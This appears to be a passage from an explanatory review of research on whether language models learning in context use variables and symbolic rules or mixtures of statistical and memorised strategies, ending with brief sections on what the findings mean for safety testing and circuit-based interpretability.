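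These networks are far simpler than language models, and XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random variations the group added. Many explanations can fit so few cases. A language model has to handle far more cases, which may rule out more explanations, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show this.

If several algorithms fit a model and all of them bind tokens to variables, we can conclude that the model uses variables without knowing which algorithm is right. We can't conclude this if one of them has no variables. For example, the heads that Yang and colleagues found for ABA and ABB might represent fixed positions in the line instead of variables. Unlike many of the explanations for XOR, the variable and position explanations would predict different behaviour on new inputs, such as prompts with extra words.

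Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behaviour. On this view, a symbolic description can be useful for ordinary prompts even if another description fits equally well. But its usefulness doesn't establish that the model *runs* that algorithm internally.

### Competing strategies

Neither uneven accuracy nor a circuit is enough by itself to show whether a model runs a symbolic algorithm. A model might have both because it uses several methods at once, some more rule-like than others. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* develops this explanation in detail for its two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains.

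There were between 4 and 2,048 training chains, each with its own table of how likely any of ten symbols is to follow any other. The four algorithms predict the next symbol as follows:

| | Using the chains from training | Using only the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts of single symbols** | find the training chains in which these symbols are about this common, and predict from their tables | predict each symbol according to how often it has occurred |
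| **Counts of pairs** | find the training chains in which these pairs are likely, and predict from their tables | predict according to what has followed the current symbol so far |

The algorithm in the bottom right corner is a statistical relative of an induction head. With n(i) for the number of times symbol i has been followed by another symbol, and n(i, j) for the number of times that symbol was j:

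- probability of j after i = (1 + n(i, j)) / (10 + n(i))

If the current symbol has occurred ten times before and "B" followed it six of those times, the probability of "B" is 7/20, or 0.35. The formula treats all symbols alike, so this algorithm is token-invariant.

The algorithm in the bottom left corner depends on memory. Suppose there are only two training chains, and the prompt is nine times as likely under the first as under the second. If the first chain gives "B" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, the algorithm gives "B" a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

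The experimenters found that a weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly. A model that gave equal weight to the two algorithms in the example would predict "B" with probability 0.405. Such a model partly follows a general rule and partly relies on what it has seen before, so the question of whether it runs the rule has no yes-or-no answer.

The weights shifted during training. With 64 chains, one model came to rely on the general rule for pairs and then, after about a thousand steps, slowly returned to the chains it had memorized. This improved its predictions on those chains but worsened them on new chains. The experimenters could predict the decline on new chains from weights they had estimated using only familiar chains. In a model with vectors four times as wide, the general rule appeared only with 16 times as many training chains, presumably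 because the wider model could memorize more of them.

A mixture like this could explain why language models copy well but not equally well for all tokens. A general copying rule would account for most of the score, while competing predictions based on word statistics would cause errors on unusual tokens. The experiment didn't test this, since it didn't vary how common the symbols were. The averages also describe the models' outputs, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model contains four separate mechanisms. There is some preliminary internal evidence, though. The experimenters could reconstruct the training chains' tables from a model's neurons when it relied on memory, but not when it relied on the general rule for pairs.

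Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view from their survey of research on language models. They recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task instead of looking for one level of sophistication that describes the whole model.

### Templates with refillable slots

*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) offers an account with fewer competing parts. In this account, a model stores templates, or schemas, picks one that fits the prompt, and puts new tokens into its slots.

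The demonstration uses a clone-structured causal graph, a sequence model that isn't a transformer and is much easier to inspect. It represents a text as a path through a network of hidden states. Each token has several states, or clones, for its different contexts, so "bank" in "river bank" and "bank" in "bank robber" can belong to different paths. The connections between states form the template, and a separate table lists which token each state produces.

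To use a template with new tokens, the model keeps the connections and changes the table, a process called rebinding. A prompt might show "[ PZ LM RT ] [ RT LM PZ ]" and then give a new list to be treated the same way. The model continues it as follows:

1. The brackets are where a list template expects them, so they act as anchors, and the model leaves their entries in the table alone.
2. Between the brackets, the template expects tokens from training but finds new ones. The model marks these slots for rebinding.
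3. Several templates still fit, including reversing a list and moving every item along by one place. The model tries the new tokens in all of them.
4. Only the reversal template puts "PZ", "LM" and "RT" in consistent slots in both lists. The model selects it and completes the new list in reverse.

The group trained such models on 13 operations on lists and grids, and tested them with tokens that were not in the training data. The best models generally identified the operation from a single example and applied it to the new tokens, and accuracy improved with the number of clones. Without rebinding, the model could not find the right template. In another test, the group gave the model one sentence with the unknown word "terras" where it predicted "planets". The model could then use "terras" to complete a different sentence about planets.

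The slots are variables in the sense meant in the claim about variable-like representations, because the template stays the same while the tokens change. But the templates are not general, because each stores a particular pattern of positions and fixed symbols, and the model has no rule for a prompt that fits no stored pattern. Similarly, moving the blank in the matrix puzzles hurt GPT-4's performance far more than changing the symbols did.

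The account explains sensitivity to layout better than sensitivity to token frequency, since a slot that accepts any token should accept rare ones too. It is still unclear whether the account applies to language models. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's layers contain many templates that mix positions and content, and that the template that best matches the prompt determines the answer. On their view, the transformer would fill the slots through attention, without changing any weights. Their paper reports no experiments that test this on transformers.

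### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues apply Marr's two levels to the whole debate, arguing that symbolic systems describe the problem that people and language models have to solve, while neural networks describe how they approximately solve it. Language, logic and computer programs all have symbolic structure, so a network trained to predict text learns from data that symbolic systems helped to produce. One would expect it to behave much as if it followed those systems' rules, and to deviate where its approximation is poor.

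On this view, a fall in accuracy on rare tokens doesn't show that the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] is the wrong description of copying, because the rule defines the right answer and the fall reflects how well the network computes it. The view is compatible with all the evidence on accuracy, but for that reason it predicts little. It also leaves open whether the network uses variables to approximate the rule.

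Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, or might work so differently that theories of the mind should do without symbols, and that the truth probably lies somewhere in between. Working out where it lies will take better experiments and an agreed account of when one system counts as implementing another. The variables that Yang and colleagues found are evidence that, on some tasks, the network's own steps have symbolic structure, not just the problem it solves.

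### What the findings imply for safety

The question matters to people who study AI risk because in-context learning happens after training. Olsson and colleagues worried that a model can therefore acquire new abilities from a prompt. If this learning worked for any content, tests of the finished model could miss abilities that appear only with the right prompt.

Niu and colleagues consider this worry overstated. They argue that in-context learning remains tied to the statistics of the training data, and they conjecture that a model's general abilities have a theoretical upper bound that learning from a prompt can't exceed.

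There must be some bound on what a model with fixed weights and a limited prompt length can do, but the data provide little evidence about whether it rules out anything dangerous. Niu and colleagues don't derive the bound or estimate where it lies. Their evidence on frequency concerns the copying of random tokens, but someone could describe a harmful task entirely in common words. They also tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and scored only one output token. By writing out their reasoning or running code, models can do tasks that they can't do in one step, as GPT-4 did with letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets.

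Niu and colleagues also challenge the fear that harmful abilities, such as deceiving users, could emerge late in training without warning, though none of their tasks involved deception. They note that in-context learning was detectable after only 1,000 steps, and they think it develops predictably. Predictable development fits translation better than copying, which appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, or the swapped capitals, where performance fluctuated throughout.

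### What the findings imply for interpretability

Niu and colleagues further object that researchers who study circuits often assume that models implement symbolic functions. This is a fair criticism of any study that identifies a circuit from common words in one layout and then describes it as a general rule. It doesn't apply to circuit research in general, because a circuit can also perform a statistical calculation or match tokens by similarity. Yang and colleagues measured how much the tokens influenced the heads they studied instead of assuming there was no influence, and so did Wessel.

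The copying experiments give a good reason to test circuits on more varied prompts, though they can't show that any published circuit is wrong, since Niu and colleagues didn't examine individual heads. Researchers could find a circuit using prompts with common tokens, use it to predict the model's answers to prompts with rare tokens or a different layout, and check whether the predictions hold. Beckmann and Queloz note that the mix of crude and rule-like mechanisms also affects how far people can trust a model. Anyone who wants to use a circuit as evidence that a model is safe would need to know how the model behaves on unusual inputs, where another mechanism is most likely to take over.
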